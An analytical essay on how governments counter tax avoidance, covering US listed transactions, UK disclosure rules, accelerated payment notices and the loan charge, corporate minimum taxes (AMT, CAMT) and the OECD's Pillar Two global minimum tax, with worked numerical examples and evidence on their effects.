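In *CIC Services* (2021) the Supreme Court let an adviser challenge a reporting notice without first disobeying it and risking a penalty. In *Mann Construction* (2022) the Sixth Circuit set aside a listing because the IRS had issued it without a public comment period. The Tax Court reached the same conclusion about the easement notice in *Green Valley* later that year, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed in *Green Rock* (2024).

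The Treasury responded by reissuing its listings as regulations, as Temple Law's *IRS and Treasury Issue Final Syndicated Conservation Easement Regulations* (2025) explains. It proposed the easement regulation in December 2022, received 26 comments, held a hearing and finalized it on 8 October 2024. In January 2025 it finalized another covering certain small insurance companies like those Sunil Patel had used.

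The easement regulation took 22 months, whereas the IRS listed Son of BOSS less than eight months after its first notice on BOSS. The comment period therefore weakens the main advantage of a listing, which is speed, and gives promoters warning that one is coming. A new listing can still apply to older deals, which participants must report if the time limit for assessing tax was open when the IRS listed the transaction. Some commenters called this an unlawful taking of property or even involuntary servitude. The IRS answered that it was only imposing a present duty to file a form.

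Public comment also improved the rule. The final version excused people who had already reported under the old notice and clarified that an offer of less than 2.5 times the investment generally falls outside the listing.

### Reporting by hallmark

The IRS can list only schemes it already knows about. Britain's Disclosure of Tax Avoidance Schemes regime (DOTAS), which began in August 2004, is designed to reveal schemes that HMRC has never seen. Promoters must report a scheme if a tax advantage is one of its main benefits and it has at least one "hallmark", a feature typical of marketed avoidance. Examples are a premium fee, a wish to keep the design secret from HMRC or competitors, and standardised documents. Promoters generally have five days to report after offering the scheme to clients. HMRC issues a reference number, which clients must put on their tax returns.

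Reports of this kind can lead to a quick change in the law, as with the property loss scheme of March 2012. The scheme reference number also lets officials find users without auditing returns at random. But it does not mean HMRC has approved a scheme, and HMRC has had to warn taxpayers about promoters who suggest it does.

Hallmarks are proxies too, and a promoter may be able to remove one, for instance by dropping a confidentiality clause or spreading his fee across several services. Broader hallmarks are harder to avoid but produce more reports of ordinary transactions, which officials have to read. The first British rules covered only certain employment and financial schemes. In 2006 the government extended them to income tax, corporation tax and capital gains tax generally.

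The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, recommended similar rules in 2015 under Action 12 of its project against profit shifting. It described options, including hallmarks for cross-border schemes, but did not require its members to adopt any of them.

The European Union made reporting compulsory for cross-border arrangements in a 2018 directive known as DAC6. Advisers, or in some cases taxpayers, must report an arrangement with a listed hallmark within 30 days, and national tax authorities share the reports. Some hallmarks count only if a tax advantage was a main benefit of the arrangement, while others apply whatever its purpose. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that the directive could not require lawyers bound by professional secrecy to notify other advisers of their duty to report.

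### Why fewer reports may not mean less avoidance

Governments often judge these regimes by the number of reports they receive. Suppose promoters sell 100 schemes in a year and report 80. If reports fall to 40 the next year, promoters may be selling 50 schemes and still reporting 80 percent of them, or still selling 100 and hiding more. Changing the hallmarks can also alter the count, even if promoters behave as before.

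A fall in the number of disclosure forms can be misleading, as the easement figures show. The IRS received 39,619 forms in 2017 and 15,499 in 2018, according to a letter reproduced in Tax Notes. The 2017 total was higher because it included reports for 2016 and earlier years. The forms filed in 2018 mostly concerned the 2017 tax year, when deductions rose by 13 percent. In July 2018 the IRS told Congress that there were signs of a slowdown, but its data were incomplete, and deductions for 2018 reached $9.2 billion.

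A rising count, like the one for British partnership loss schemes, is just as hard to interpret. An independent measure, such as the deductions claimed for easements, helps separate changes in avoidance from changes in reporting, but the deductions show only what happened after the listing. To estimate the listing's effect, a researcher would need a comparison, either with a similar shelter that the IRS had not listed or with taxpayers whom the reporting rules did not cover.

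Since 2014, HMRC has been able to demand the disputed tax on a scheme with a DOTAS reference number before a court decides the case. This makes disclosed schemes less attractive to clients, but it also gives promoters a stronger reason to argue that their schemes have none of the hallmarks that require disclosure.

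## The case for pursuing promoters and collecting first: the United Kingdom after 2014

Before 2014, someone who bought an avoidance scheme in Britain usually kept the disputed tax until the dispute ended. HMRC learned who the users were through disclosure, but it still had to investigate them and win a test case. In 2012 it had 41,000 open avoidance cases with about £10 billion at stake, according to Towler's *HMRC fails to halt £10bn of tax avoidance schemes*. Changing the law to close schemes had not stopped promoters from selling new ones. The National Audit Office counted 93 changes in tax law that HMRC had initiated against avoidance since 2004, yet promoters had disclosed more than 100 new schemes in each of the previous four years.

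### Why a losing scheme could pay

Suppose a client pays a promoter £10,000 for a scheme that is supposed to save her £100,000 of income tax. She invests the other £90,000 at 6 percent a year. Eight years later a court rules against the scheme, and she owes the £100,000 plus simple interest at 3 percent a year, or £124,000 in all. By then her investment has grown to about £143,400, so she is about £19,400 better off than if she had paid the tax on time.

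If she has to hand over the £100,000 at the start, she can't invest it, and losing costs her the whole fee. She still has some chance of a refund, since HMRC was winning 80 percent of the cases that went to court, not counting settlements, according to the Law Society of Scotland's *Accelerated payments rules bring £2bn harvest to HMRC*. At 6 percent interest, a one-in-five chance of getting £100,000 back in eight years is worth about £12,500 today, which barely covers the fee. A one-in-ten chance is worth about £6,300, which is less than the fee.

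### Follower notices and accelerated payments

The Finance Act 2014 created two notices that HMRC can send to users. A follower notice goes to someone whose scheme has already failed in another taxpayer's case. She can settle, or continue her dispute and risk a penalty of up to 50 percent of the disputed tax, as HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2018 to 2019)* explains. If £100,000 is in dispute and the maximum penalty applies, she would pay £100,000 if she settled and £150,000 if she fought and lost. Ignoring interest and legal costs, fighting is worthwhile only if she has more than a one-in-three chance of winning.

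An accelerated payment notice requires a user to pay the disputed tax within 90 days, while the dispute continues. HMRC can send one to a user under investigation if, for example, the promoter has disclosed the scheme under DOTAS. A user who wins the dispute gets the money back.

HMRC sent the first notices to about 30 users in August 2014, demanding £29 million. The users paid over 99 percent of it on time, according to HMRC's *Accelerated payment notices bring in millions from tax avoidance schemes*. In 2014–15, HMRC issued 10,000 accelerated payment notices, along with 379 follower notices covering more than £170 million (Accountancy Age's *10,000 accelerated payment notices issued by HMRC* (2015)). Within about three years it had issued more than 75,000 accelerated payment notices and collected over £4 billion, according to HMRC's *Payment policy nets more than £4bn from tax avoiders*.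 HMRC would have collected much of this tax later anyway, so the £4 billion overstates what the notices added to revenue.

Users had no right of appeal against an accelerated payment notice. They could ask a judge to review whether HMRC had acted lawfully, but HMRC won the first six of these cases. In December 2016 HMRC withdrew 4,300 notices that it had sent in error, according to International Adviser's *Accelerated payment demands net £1.3bn for HMRC*. The average demand on individuals and small companies was £74,000, which they had to find within 90 days.

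HMRC eventually withdrew more than 9,000 notices, roughly a tenth of the total. In 2019–20 it withdrew 370 and issued only 220, according to *HMRC withdrew more Accelerated Payment Notices than it issued last year*, an analysis by the London law firm RPC. City A.M.'s *HMRC did not issue a single Accelerated Payment Notice last year* reports a later year with no new notices. A partner at RPC thought HMRC had realised that many of the notices were unlawful. But HMRC had also finished sending notices for the schemes already under investigation in 2014, and by 2020 promoters seldom disclosed new schemes voluntarily.

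### Did avoidance fall?

HMRC estimates that schemes sold to individuals cost £1.5 billion in 2005–06 and £1.3 billion in 2013–14. This fell to about £0.6 billion in 2018–19 and £0.4 billion in 2020–21. By March 2025 the estimate was £0.5 billion, according to *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance*. HMRC revises its statistics, and these figures come from different editions, but they suggest that most of the fall came after the 2014 act.

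HMRC gives much of the credit to the new notices and the general anti-abuse rule of 2013, which it says "fundamentally changed the economics of avoidance". The National Audit Office also concluded in 2020 that HMRC had reduced losses by targeting the incentives behind mass-marketed schemes, according to a summary in East Devon Watch's *Tackling the tax gap* (2020). The reforms came so close together that the totals can't show how much each contributed.

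The number of people using schemes did not fall in the same way.

| Users of schemes | 2014–15 | 2016–17 | 2017–18 | 2018–19 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26,000 | 28,000 | 44,000 | 40,000 | 31,000 |
| Employers | 4,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |

The figures are from HMRC's *Use of marketed tax avoidance schemes in the UK (2020 to 2021)* (2022), which attributes the jump in 2017–18 mainly to better detection. The counts for recent years also tend to rise as HMRC finishes its cases. In 2020 it estimated that about 30,000 individuals had used schemes in 2018–19, and in 2022 it raised the estimate to 40,000. Its count for 2022–23 was about 36,000.

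The lost tax per user, including employers, fell from about £46,000 in 2013–14 to about £12,500 in 2020–21. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that the typical user was avoiding much less tax than before.

### From film partnerships to loans

In 2013–14, schemes that created artificial losses made up 35 percent of the avoidance market. Wealthy investors bought them, often through partnerships that claimed to be in the film business. One partnership, Eclipse 35, claimed to trade in Disney film rights, with £635 million of tax at stake before HMRC defeated it. By 2018–19 the share of loss schemes had fallen to 1 percent, while schemes that disguised pay as loans or other untaxed payments had grown from 60 percent to 98 percent.

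It is hard to tell from these shares whether avoidance moved from one kind of scheme to the other. If they are shares of lost tax, disguised pay cost about £780 million in 2013–14 and £590 million in 2018–19, so most loss schemes disappeared without a matching increase elsewhere. If they are shares of users, the number of people and employers in disguised pay schemes nearly doubled. Neither calculation follows the same people over time.

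Many of the later schemes depend on an umbrella company, a business that employs temporary workers on behalf of recruitment agencies and their clients. It should deduct tax from their wages through Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the British payroll system. In a scheme, the company instead pays the worker a small taxed salary and arranges for her to receive the rest as a loan, usually from an offshore trust, that she will never have to repay.

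HMRC describes a Manchester social worker it calls Beth. Her recruitment agency introduced her to a scheme that promised higher take-home pay, and her employment contract did not mention loans. Her payslips showed an average of £790 a month, and another £2,100 a month came as a loan. Over two tax years she received £36,000 and declared £11,000. The scheme would have saved her £5,300 in tax and national insurance, a payroll tax, but she settled with HMRC and paid that amount.

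The sellers changed too. By 2020, large accountancy firms and banks had mostly left the market, and 20 to 30 specialist promoters, some offshore, ran most of the schemes. By 2022 they were using 70 to 80 umbrella companies, which typically closed within two or three years and were replaced by new ones. Promoters also relabelled the untaxed payment as a grant, a salary advance or an annuity. The Ferret reported that one Glasgow firm paid health and energy workers partly through a "share payment" or "option payment".

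Renaming a payment is about the smallest change a promoter can make to a blocked scheme, and HMRC says it does not work. But the promoter can still profit, because he collects his fee before the client learns that she owes the tax. HMRC suspects that most recent users did not look closely at what they had joined. Demanding tax early deters a wealthy investor who compares returns more than it deters a nurse who thinks her payroll company has already dealt with her tax.

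### The loan charge

HMRC had tried to tax payments into employee trusts as earnings, but it lost in *Dextra* (2002) and *Sempra* (2008), according to Mondaq's *M R Currell Limited*. Parliament responded in 2011 with a broad rule that taxes an employee when a third party, such as a trust, takes a "relevant step" to reward her, including making a loan. In 2016 the government said that the rule had protected £3.9 billion, slightly more than it had expected, but by then promoters had designed new schemes to get round it.

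In 2017 the Supreme Court decided a case about employee trusts at Rangers, the Glasgow football club. It held that if an employee agrees to have her pay sent to a trust, the money counts as her earnings when the trust receives it. In the same year Parliament enacted the loan charge to tax the loans people had already taken. Users could repay their loans or settle the tax for the years in which they had received them. Otherwise, all loans still outstanding on 5 April 2019 counted as income in a single year.

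This could produce a very large bill. Suppose a contractor took £20,000 of loans a year for five years and avoided 20 percent tax on them, or £20,000 in total. If the charge adds £100,000 to her income in one year and all of it falls in the 40 percent band, she owes £40,000.

The original charge covered loans made as far back as April 1999, 12 years before the rule that clearly taxed them. Critics called this retrospective. HMRC replied that the schemes had never worked, and the Rangers decision supported that view for pay that employees had redirected to a trust. But someone using a scheme in 2008 could have cited two cases that HMRC had lost.

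Lord Morse, a former head of the National Audit Office, reviewed the charge in 2019. He concluded that the government was right to try to collect the tax and should keep the charge, with changes. The government accepted all but one of his 20 recommendations and shortened the period the charge covered from 20 years to nine, which removed most loans made before the 2011 rule. The Court of Appeal gave critics some further support in *Currell* (2026), a case about a loan made before that rule. It held that paying a loan through a third party does not turn it into earnings if the same loan made directly would not have been earnings.

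Critics also objected that workers had to pay the tax while promoters kept their fees. Some users told HMRC that they had to join a scheme to get a job, although HMRC said in 2020 that it had seen no paperwork to confirm this. An employer is supposed to deduct the tax, but in 2022 the Court of Appeal confirmed that the employee is still liable for it, according to the government's *Loan charge review*. Some promoters used the charge to sell another scheme to people with large bills, claiming it would remove what they owed.

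### Better terms for those who waited

A second review of the loan charge, by the tax adviser and former HMRC official Ray McCann, appeared in November 2025. By then about 12,000 people had settled and 32,000 had not, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs and contractors urge UK government to U-turn*. A minister told Parliament that the government accepted McCann's conclusion that the charge was an extraordinary policy that needed an exceptional response (Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of the Loan Charge*).

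The legislation for a new settlement took effect on 5 August 2026. HMRC now taxes the money at the rates for the years in which people earned it, charges no late payment interest, and takes £5,000 off every bill. It also makes an allowance for fees paid to promoters, according to London Loves Business' *HMRC loan charge scheme offers major liability cuts*. The contractor who owed £40,000 would owe at most £15,000. HMRC expects most bills to fall by at least half and about a third of participants to pay nothing, according to 4ni's *HMRC Launches Loan Charge Settlement Scheme Offering Major Bill Reductions* (2026).

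People who had already settled do not get the new terms. A cross-party group of MPs called this "manifestly unfair". One contractor, who agreed in 2020 to pay a six-figure sum, told Computer Weekly that those who "sat back and did nothing" were now getting better treatment. The government describes its response as fair and proportionate, and the old bills were so large that many people might never have paid them. But the new terms reward users who delayed, which Parliament had tried to prevent in 2014. Someone in a dispute with HMRC today may reasonably wonder whether a later government will make a better offer.

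### Sanctions on promoters

The 2014 act also let HMRC impose conditions on how a promoter does business and monitor promoters who break them. In 2017 Parliament added a penalty for "enablers", such as lawyers who help to set up an abusive scheme that later fails. Five years later HMRC had sent more than 230 requests for information to promoters and suspected enablers but was still preparing its first penalties.

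Laws passed in 2021 and 2022 let HMRC act without waiting for a scheme to fail in court. It can publish the names of suspected schemes and their promoters, and it can issue a stop notice, which orders a promoter to stop selling a particular scheme. Ignoring a stop notice later became a crime. By the end of 2024 HMRC had named 135 schemes and 129 promoters, and had charged penalties of more than £41 million for breaches of stop notices. In September 2025 HMRC added a practising barrister to its published list for the first time.

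In *Is HMRC fighting the right fight on avoidance schemes?* (2024), the campaign group TaxWatch found no evidence of criminal prosecutions of promoters in the previous five years and doubted that HMRC would ever collect one £1 million penalty. HMRC says that courts have convicted more than 20 people, most of them promoters, over arrangements sold as tax avoidance. However, it gave the same figure in 2020 and 2022, which suggests few new convictions in between. The number of active promoters has stayed at 20 to 30 since 2020 because new ones replace those who leave.

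A stop notice covers only one scheme, so a promoter can start another. The Finance Act 2026 goes further by banning anyone from promoting an arrangement that has no realistic prospect of producing the promised tax advantage. HMRC can ban other types of arrangement by regulation. Offenders face up to two years in prison, or a civil penalty of up to £1 million plus £5,000 for each participant, according to RPC's *HMRC Issues Guidance On New Prohibition Of Promotion Regime* (2026). A promoter with 500 clients could owe £3.5 million.

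The act also lets HMRC order banks, insurers and other suppliers to stop serving a promoter who breaks the ban, and demand information from people it reasonably suspects of being connected with a scheme. Since March 2026 HMRC has been able to fine people directly for failing to disclose a scheme, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Tax Authority Issues Guidance on Avoidance Scheme Penalties* (2026).

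The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body for tax advisers, supports the aim but points out that most remaining promoters have some presence offshore, where the measures may not reach them. Advisers also worry about the new criminal offences, which do not require prosecutors to prove dishonesty or intent. Tax Adviser's *Finance Bill 2025-26* warns that this could deter honest advice where the law is unclear. The measures may therefore pose a greater risk to British accountants who make mistakes than to promoters who operate through foreign companies.

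The government also planned a reform that does not depend on catching promoters. From April 2026, recruitment agencies would be responsible for PAYE on umbrella company workers, or the business using the workers would be if there is no agency. An agency with regular clients can't disappear as easily as an umbrella company that lasts two years, so it has good reason to check how the umbrella company pays people. The government expected this to greatly reduce promoters' opportunities, but HMRC's latest count of scheme users, for 2022–23, is too old to test that.

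## The case for a floor under the tax paid: minimum taxes

A ban, a substance test or a reporting duty works only if someone can recognise the scheme. A minimum tax instead sets a floor on a company's total tax relative to its profit, and charges the company for any shortfall.

Suppose a company earns $1 billion, owes $210 million at a 21 percent rate, and uses shelters to cut the bill to $40 million. Under a 15 percent floor it owes another $110 million, whether it used a lease, an insurance policy or a scheme officials don't yet know about. The company still saves $60 million by using shelters, so the floor does not end avoidance, but any shelter beyond that point would add fees without lowering its tax.

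### The American corporate minimum tax of 1986

In 1985 the campaign group Citizens for Tax Justice reported that 50 of 275 highly profitable American companies had paid no federal income tax between 1981 and 1984. One of them, Boeing, had earned more than $2 billion, according to Brookings' *The corporate AMT*.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 created an alternative minimum tax (AMT) for corporations. Congress modelled it on a minimum tax that individuals had paid since 1979, according to the IRS analysts Treubert and Pavelko in *The Alternative Minimum Tax*. *Alternative Minimum Tax Provisions Under the Tax Reform Act of 1986* (1987) explains that Congress wanted to stop anyone with substantial economic income from escaping tax through exclusions, deductions or credits.

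A company worked out its tax in the usual way, then again at 20 percent on a broader measure of income, and paid whichever was higher. From 1987 to 1989 the minimum tax was

20% × (T + P + ½ × (B − T − P))

where T is taxable income, P the tax breaks that Congress had listed for adding back, and B book income, the profit in the company's financial statements. If B was smaller than T + P, the last part counted as zero.

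Suppose a company reported a 1988 profit of $100 million to shareholders and $20 million to the IRS, and had $20 million of listed tax breaks. Its ordinary tax, at a 34 percent rate, would have been $6.8 million. To calculate its minimum tax, the company would have added to the $20 million of taxable profit the $20 million of tax breaks and half of the other $60 million it reported to shareholders. The total is $70 million, so at a 20 percent rate its minimum tax would have been $14 million.

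Book income is an attractive base because companies usually want to show the IRS a low profit and their shareholders a high one, as the Tax Policy Center's *What is the Book Minimum Tax on corporations?* points out. In the example, reporting $10 million less to shareholders would have saved only $1 million in tax.

### Did companies report lower profits?

Early studies suggested that some companies did. Gramlich found that companies used accruals, which are accounting entries that record income or costs before or after the cash moves, to lower their reported profits in 1987, the first year of the charge on book income. He also found some evidence that they had raised their reported profits in 1986. Dhaliwal and Wang, in *The effect of book income adjustment in the 1986 alternative minimum tax*, found that companies likely to face the charge reduced it by shifting differences between book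 and taxable income from one year to another.

Richmond (2024), in *Firm Responses to Book Income Alternative Minimum Taxes*, argues that earlier estimates were too large. Like Dhaliwal and Wang, he compared companies that had recently paid little tax, and so were likely to face the minimum tax, with companies that had paid more. But even if the law stays the same, a company that pays unusually little tax in one period tends to pay more in the next, and the gap between its book and taxable income tends to shrink. Researchers who simply compare the two groups therefore mistake this change for avoidance.

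To correct for this, Richmond sorted companies the same way using data from years before the charge existed. He measured how much the gap shrank in those years and subtracted that from the change after 1987. His main sample had 845 public companies.

Without the correction, he estimated an elasticity of 1.65, which implies that a 10 percent tax on extra book income would lead companies to report about 16 percent less of it. The correction reduced the estimate to −0.03, or practically no response, though the margin of error still allows for a fall of about 6 percent in reported book income. He also found no sign that companies cut production or investment.

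Companies with weaker reasons to report high profits, such as those whose managers received less performance pay, did seem to avoid the charge more. This fits Richmond's explanation that other companies cared too much about their reported profits to reduce them. However, his sample includes only companies that made a profit in every year from 1981 to 1992. The charge also lasted just three years, so planners had little time to find ways around it.

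In 1990 Congress replaced book income with a broad measure built from tax rules, according to GAO's *Experience With the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax*. Brookings' *The limits of the new corporate AMT* reports that the minimum tax lasted until 2017 and raised only $26.1 billion in its 31 years. One reason it raised so little was that companies could subtract their minimum tax payments from ordinary tax in later years. This credit cost the government 40 percent of the minimum tax's revenue in the final decade.

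### The 15 percent tax of 2022

Congress tried again in 2022, after another campaign group reported that 55 of the largest American corporations paid no federal income tax for 2020. The new corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT) is 15 percent of adjusted book income and generally applies to corporations whose adjusted book income averages more than $1 billion a year, according to the IRS's *Corporate alternative minimum tax*.

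The Joint Committee on Taxation expected the corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT) to raise $222 billion over ten years. The Congressional Research Service's *The 15% Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* cites a study that put the number of companies affected at about 80. The CAMT gives companies a credit against later tax. The Tax Foundation estimated that the credit would reduce the ten-year increase in companies' tax from $249 billion to $197 billion.

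Investors expected the tax to cost companies money. *Investor Perceptions of the Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax* found that the shares of targeted companies lost about 1.4 to 1.8 percent of their value relative to others as the bill went through Congress, consistent with the official forecast. Shares of the companies best able to manipulate their profits did no better than the rest.

The first reported payments, which the accounting professors Andrew Belnap and Jeffrey Hoopes discuss in Bloomberg Government's *The New CAMT Does Not Meaningfully Alter Corporate Tax Outcomes* (2026), are far below that forecast. In annual reports for 2024, 15 public companies disclosed that they had paid the tax, and five of them reported a total of $572 million. The Joint Committee had expected more than $34 billion that year. The true total is higher, because some companies gave no figure and the count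 excludes private companies, but it would have to be about 60 times as large to match the forecast.

Belnap and Hoopes also examined corporations with average profits of at least $1 billion. Their cash taxes rose from 18–20 percent of profit before the CAMT to 22 percent in 2023 and 2024. But 22 of them paid no cash tax in 2022, and the number was the same in each of the next two years.

In a survey of 64 tax executives from the Tax Executives Institute, 60 percent said the CAMT had not changed their company's tax planning, 23 percent said planning had increased, and 13 percent said it had decreased. The institute's members have to do the extra paperwork, so they may judge the tax harshly.

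### How exceptions weaken the American floor

Part of the shortfall comes from the adjustments to book income. The statute makes 14 of them, according to Holland & Knight's *Treasury Department And IRS Provide Additional Corporate Alternative Minimum Tax Relief* (2026). Companies keep the benefit of accelerated depreciation, for example, and can also use research and foreign tax credits.

In 2025 Congress let companies deduct research costs immediately, including costs from earlier years that they had not yet deducted. If a company claimed several years of deductions together, its regular tax could have fallen below the minimum, and it would have lost part of the benefit. In February 2026 the Treasury Department also let companies subtract these costs from the income on which they pay the corporate alternative minimum tax (CAMT).

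Kevin Salinger, a Treasury official, argued that the CAMT was aimed at "aggressive tax avoidance", not routine business (Mondaq, *CAMT Guidance Catches Up To R&D Relief*, 2026). Some of the tax's original supporters in Congress disagree. Senator Ron Wyden led an attempt to overturn another Treasury notice, which lets corporations choose how to count income from partnerships. His office put the notice's cost at $10.3 billion (Common Dreams, *Resolution Aims to Undo ‘Hidden’ $10 Billion Trump Tax Giveaway*, 2026). Parts of the guidance were still interim in September 2026, when accountants asked for changes to the rules for financially troubled companies (O'Bannon, *AICPA Requests Modifications to Interim CAMT Guidance Application for Financially Troubled Companies*, 2026).

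This dispute is hard to avoid under any minimum tax. A floor applies without identifying schemes, so it limits a research subsidy that Congress enacted on purpose as well as a shelter. To preserve the subsidy, Congress has to write an exception, which companies can then use to pay less than 15 percent.

### From transaction rules to a global floor

Multinational companies can also reduce their tax by moving profit between countries. Suppose a company in a country with a 30 percent tax rate transfers a patent to a subsidiary in a country with a 5 percent rate, then pays the subsidiary $100 million a year to use it. The company saves $25 million a year even if the subsidiary has hardly any staff.

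In 2013 the OECD and the G20, a group of large economies, began a project against "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS). In 2015 they published 15 recommended actions, many of them aimed at particular techniques. Action 2 covered hybrid arrangements, which exploit differences between two countries' laws. Action 4 limited deductions for interest, and Action 12 dealt with disclosure.

Such rules can make a technique less useful, but companies still have a reason to look for another because the gap between tax rates remains. Governments also compete to attract companies with low rates, and a rule against artificial transactions does not apply to a company that moves real staff to a low-tax country. In 2021, more than 135 countries joined an agreement that included a 15 percent minimum tax, known as Pillar Two. The tax aimed to limit both tax competition and profit shifting, as the International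 Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two* explains.

### How the global minimum tax works

The tax applies to multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million. For each country where a group operates, it first works out its effective rate E, which is the tax it pays there divided by its profit there. If E is below 15 percent, the group owes

(15% − E) × (profit − allowance)

The allowance depends on the group's payroll and tangible assets in that country. It exempts part of the profit that comes from employing people and running factories there.

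Suppose a group earns €100 million in a country, pays €5 million of tax, and has an allowance of €6 million. Its effective rate is 5 percent, so the top-up rate is 10 percent. The top-up tax is 10 percent of €94 million, or €9.4 million, and the group pays €14.4 million in all.

A floor applied separately in each country is stricter than one applied to worldwide income, such as the American CAMT. If a group earns €100 million in each of two countries and pays €25 million in one and €5 million in the other, its average rate is 15 percent. A 15 percent floor on worldwide income would therefore collect nothing, but the same floor applied in each country would collect €10 million on the group's profits in the second, ignoring the allowance.

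Three kinds of country can collect the €9.4 million, in a fixed order. GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026) explains the order:

1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect it through its own domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country has no such tax, the parent company's country can collect it under the income inclusion rule.
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule.

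Low-tax countries therefore have a good reason to adopt a domestic top-up tax. If one leaves the €9.4 million uncollected, the group may pay it to another government. Cyprus, for example, has a minimum tax and was consulting on amendments in August 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus moves to tighten minimum tax rules for large companies* (2026).

### Where planning has moved

A low tax rate is now less useful to a large group, so its advisers pay more attention to how the rules measure tax and profit. GGI Global Alliance recommends judging incentives by their value after any top-up tax.

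The form of a tax credit matters a great deal. An ordinary credit counts as a reduction in tax, but a qualified refundable credit counts as extra income. The government pays the refundable kind in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. Suppose a company earns €100 million, owes €15 million of tax and receives a credit of €10 million. The table ignores the allowance.

| € million | Ordinary credit | Refundable credit |
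|---|---|---|
| Profit counted | 100 | 110 |
| Tax counted | 5 | 15 |
| Effective rate | 5% | 13.6% |
| Top-up tax | 10 | 1.5 |
| Benefit the company keeps | 0 | 8.5 |

A government that makes its credits refundable can thus go on offering companies most of the same benefit.

Since January 2026, companies have also been able to count some other incentives as if they were tax paid. The OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026) gives the example of a company that earns 1,000 in one year and 500 in the next, in a country with a 15 percent tax rate. The country gives it an extra deduction of 1,500, so it pays no tax in either year. The company would have owed 225 in top-up tax under the earlier rules, but it can now treat the tax it saved as tax it paid. Its effective rate counts as 15 percent in both years, so it owes no top-up tax.

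That example assumes the company is below a cap, normally 5.5 percent of its payroll or depreciation in the country, whichever is larger. To count 225 of tax savings in one year, it would need payroll or depreciation of about 4,100. Only incentives based on spending or physical output qualify. A subsidy for each battery a factory makes can count, for instance, but one based on sales revenue cannot. The OECD expects these limits to preserve an effective floor while letting countries reward real investment.

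Companies can choose whether to use this treatment and for how much of a credit. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) advised groups to assess whether choosing it for all or part of their incentives could improve their position.

Hiring more people also increases the payroll allowance, but this saves little tax by itself. If the group in the earlier example raised its allowance from €6 million to €16 million, its top-up tax would fall only from €9.4 million to €8.4 million.

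Companies can also still defer tax under a minimum tax. If a company deducts the cost of a machine at once, the calculation of its tax rate for the year generally allows for the tax it will pay later, so the faster deduction does not cause a top-up.

Governments can also try to get round the floor. A country might collect €9.4 million of top-up tax and return it to the company as a grant. OECD members are working out which benefits are linked closely enough to the minimum tax to count against the company. A country could also keep tax rates low for most companies and charge more only to those that would otherwise owe top-up tax abroad. In September 2026, OECD guidance confirmed that such conditional taxes will generally not count towards the 15 percent. It also set out how countries will review one another's laws, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And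 Framework For Legislative* (2026). The floor therefore needs narrow rules of its own, some of them aimed at governments.

### The side-by-side arrangement for American groups

In January 2025 President Trump declared that the global minimum tax agreement had "no force or effect" in the United States, according to the Albany Advertiser's *Global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). His administration objected to other countries taxing American companies' income and threatened to retaliate. That June the G7 agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from the income inclusion and undertaxed profits rules. On 5 January 2026 the OECD's wider membership adopted a "side-by-side" package to carry out the agreement, according to Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System and New Safe Harbors* (2026).

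American groups still owe domestic top-up taxes abroad. If the group in the earlier example were American, the country where it earned the €100 million could collect €9.4 million. But if that country had no top-up tax, no other foreign country could collect that amount. The group would owe only whatever American tax applied to its foreign profits.

Other countries can, in principle, qualify for the exemption if they meet the same conditions. A country needs a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent and a broad tax on its companies' foreign profits. There must also be no material risk that its large groups will pay less than 15 percent overall on their domestic profits or on their foreign profits.

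A minimum tax on book income like the CAMT can satisfy the second condition even if it raises little revenue, because that condition depends on the tax's rate and how much income it covers. The last condition applies to a country's groups collectively and over time, so some American corporations could pay no tax in a particular year without the United States losing its exemption.

In the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* (2025), Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said the package "enhances tax certainty, reduces complexity, and protects tax bases". The OECD's business advisory group welcomed it partly because it averted possible retaliation, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Global Tax Deal Delivers Clarity, OECD’s Business Group Says* (2026). Zorka Milin of the Financial Accountability and Corporate Transparency Coalition told the International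 Bar Association that it "simultaneously waters down and preserves the global minimum tax".

Both halves of her verdict are reasonable. Without a deal, American retaliation might have persuaded other countries to give up the tax. But the exemption gives foreign groups a reason to move their headquarters to the United States, and American groups a reason to move profits to countries without a top-up tax. OECD members have promised to look for both effects in a review due by 2029.

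### Adoption and early evidence

More than 65 countries had begun to implement the global minimum tax by January 2026, according to CommBank's *OECD's global minimum tax deal update backed by 145 countries* (2026). The European Union adopted its directive in 2022 and Britain passed its law in 2023.

The undertaxed profits rule faces a legal challenge in Europe. A Belgian company may owe tax under the rule on the profits of a foreign company it does not own or control, only because both belong to the same group. The American Free Chamber of Commerce argues that this violates the right to property, among other principles. In September 2026 Belgium's Constitutional Court allowed the case to continue at the EU's Court of Justice despite the side-by-side deal, according to Mondaq's *Belgian Constitutional Court Allows Landmark UTPR Case (Pillar Two) To Continue* (2026). If that court strikes down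 the rule, EU countries will no longer be able to collect top-up tax that neither the low-tax country nor the parent company's country has claimed.

The OECD plans to consider publishing anonymous totals from companies' returns, which would show how much top-up tax countries collect. But a small total could mean either that the tax had failed or that it had worked. If the low-tax country in the earlier example raised its own rate to 15 percent, the top-up would fall to zero even though the group was paying more. Researchers will also need to measure where companies report profit and how much total tax they pay there.

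### New proxies in place of old ones

A minimum tax still needs proxies. It defines profit, tax and real activity instead of a forbidden transaction, and planners can look for gaps in those definitions.

Richmond's results suggest that reported profit can be a fairly robust proxy, because companies have other reasons to keep it high. The definition of tax paid has proved weaker, because it now includes some tax that companies never paid. Governments wrote that exception to protect their own tax incentives, and Congress and the Treasury made many of the adjustments to the CAMT for the same reason. In these cases the floor is weaker mainly because governments want to keep subsidising companies, which better drafting would not change.

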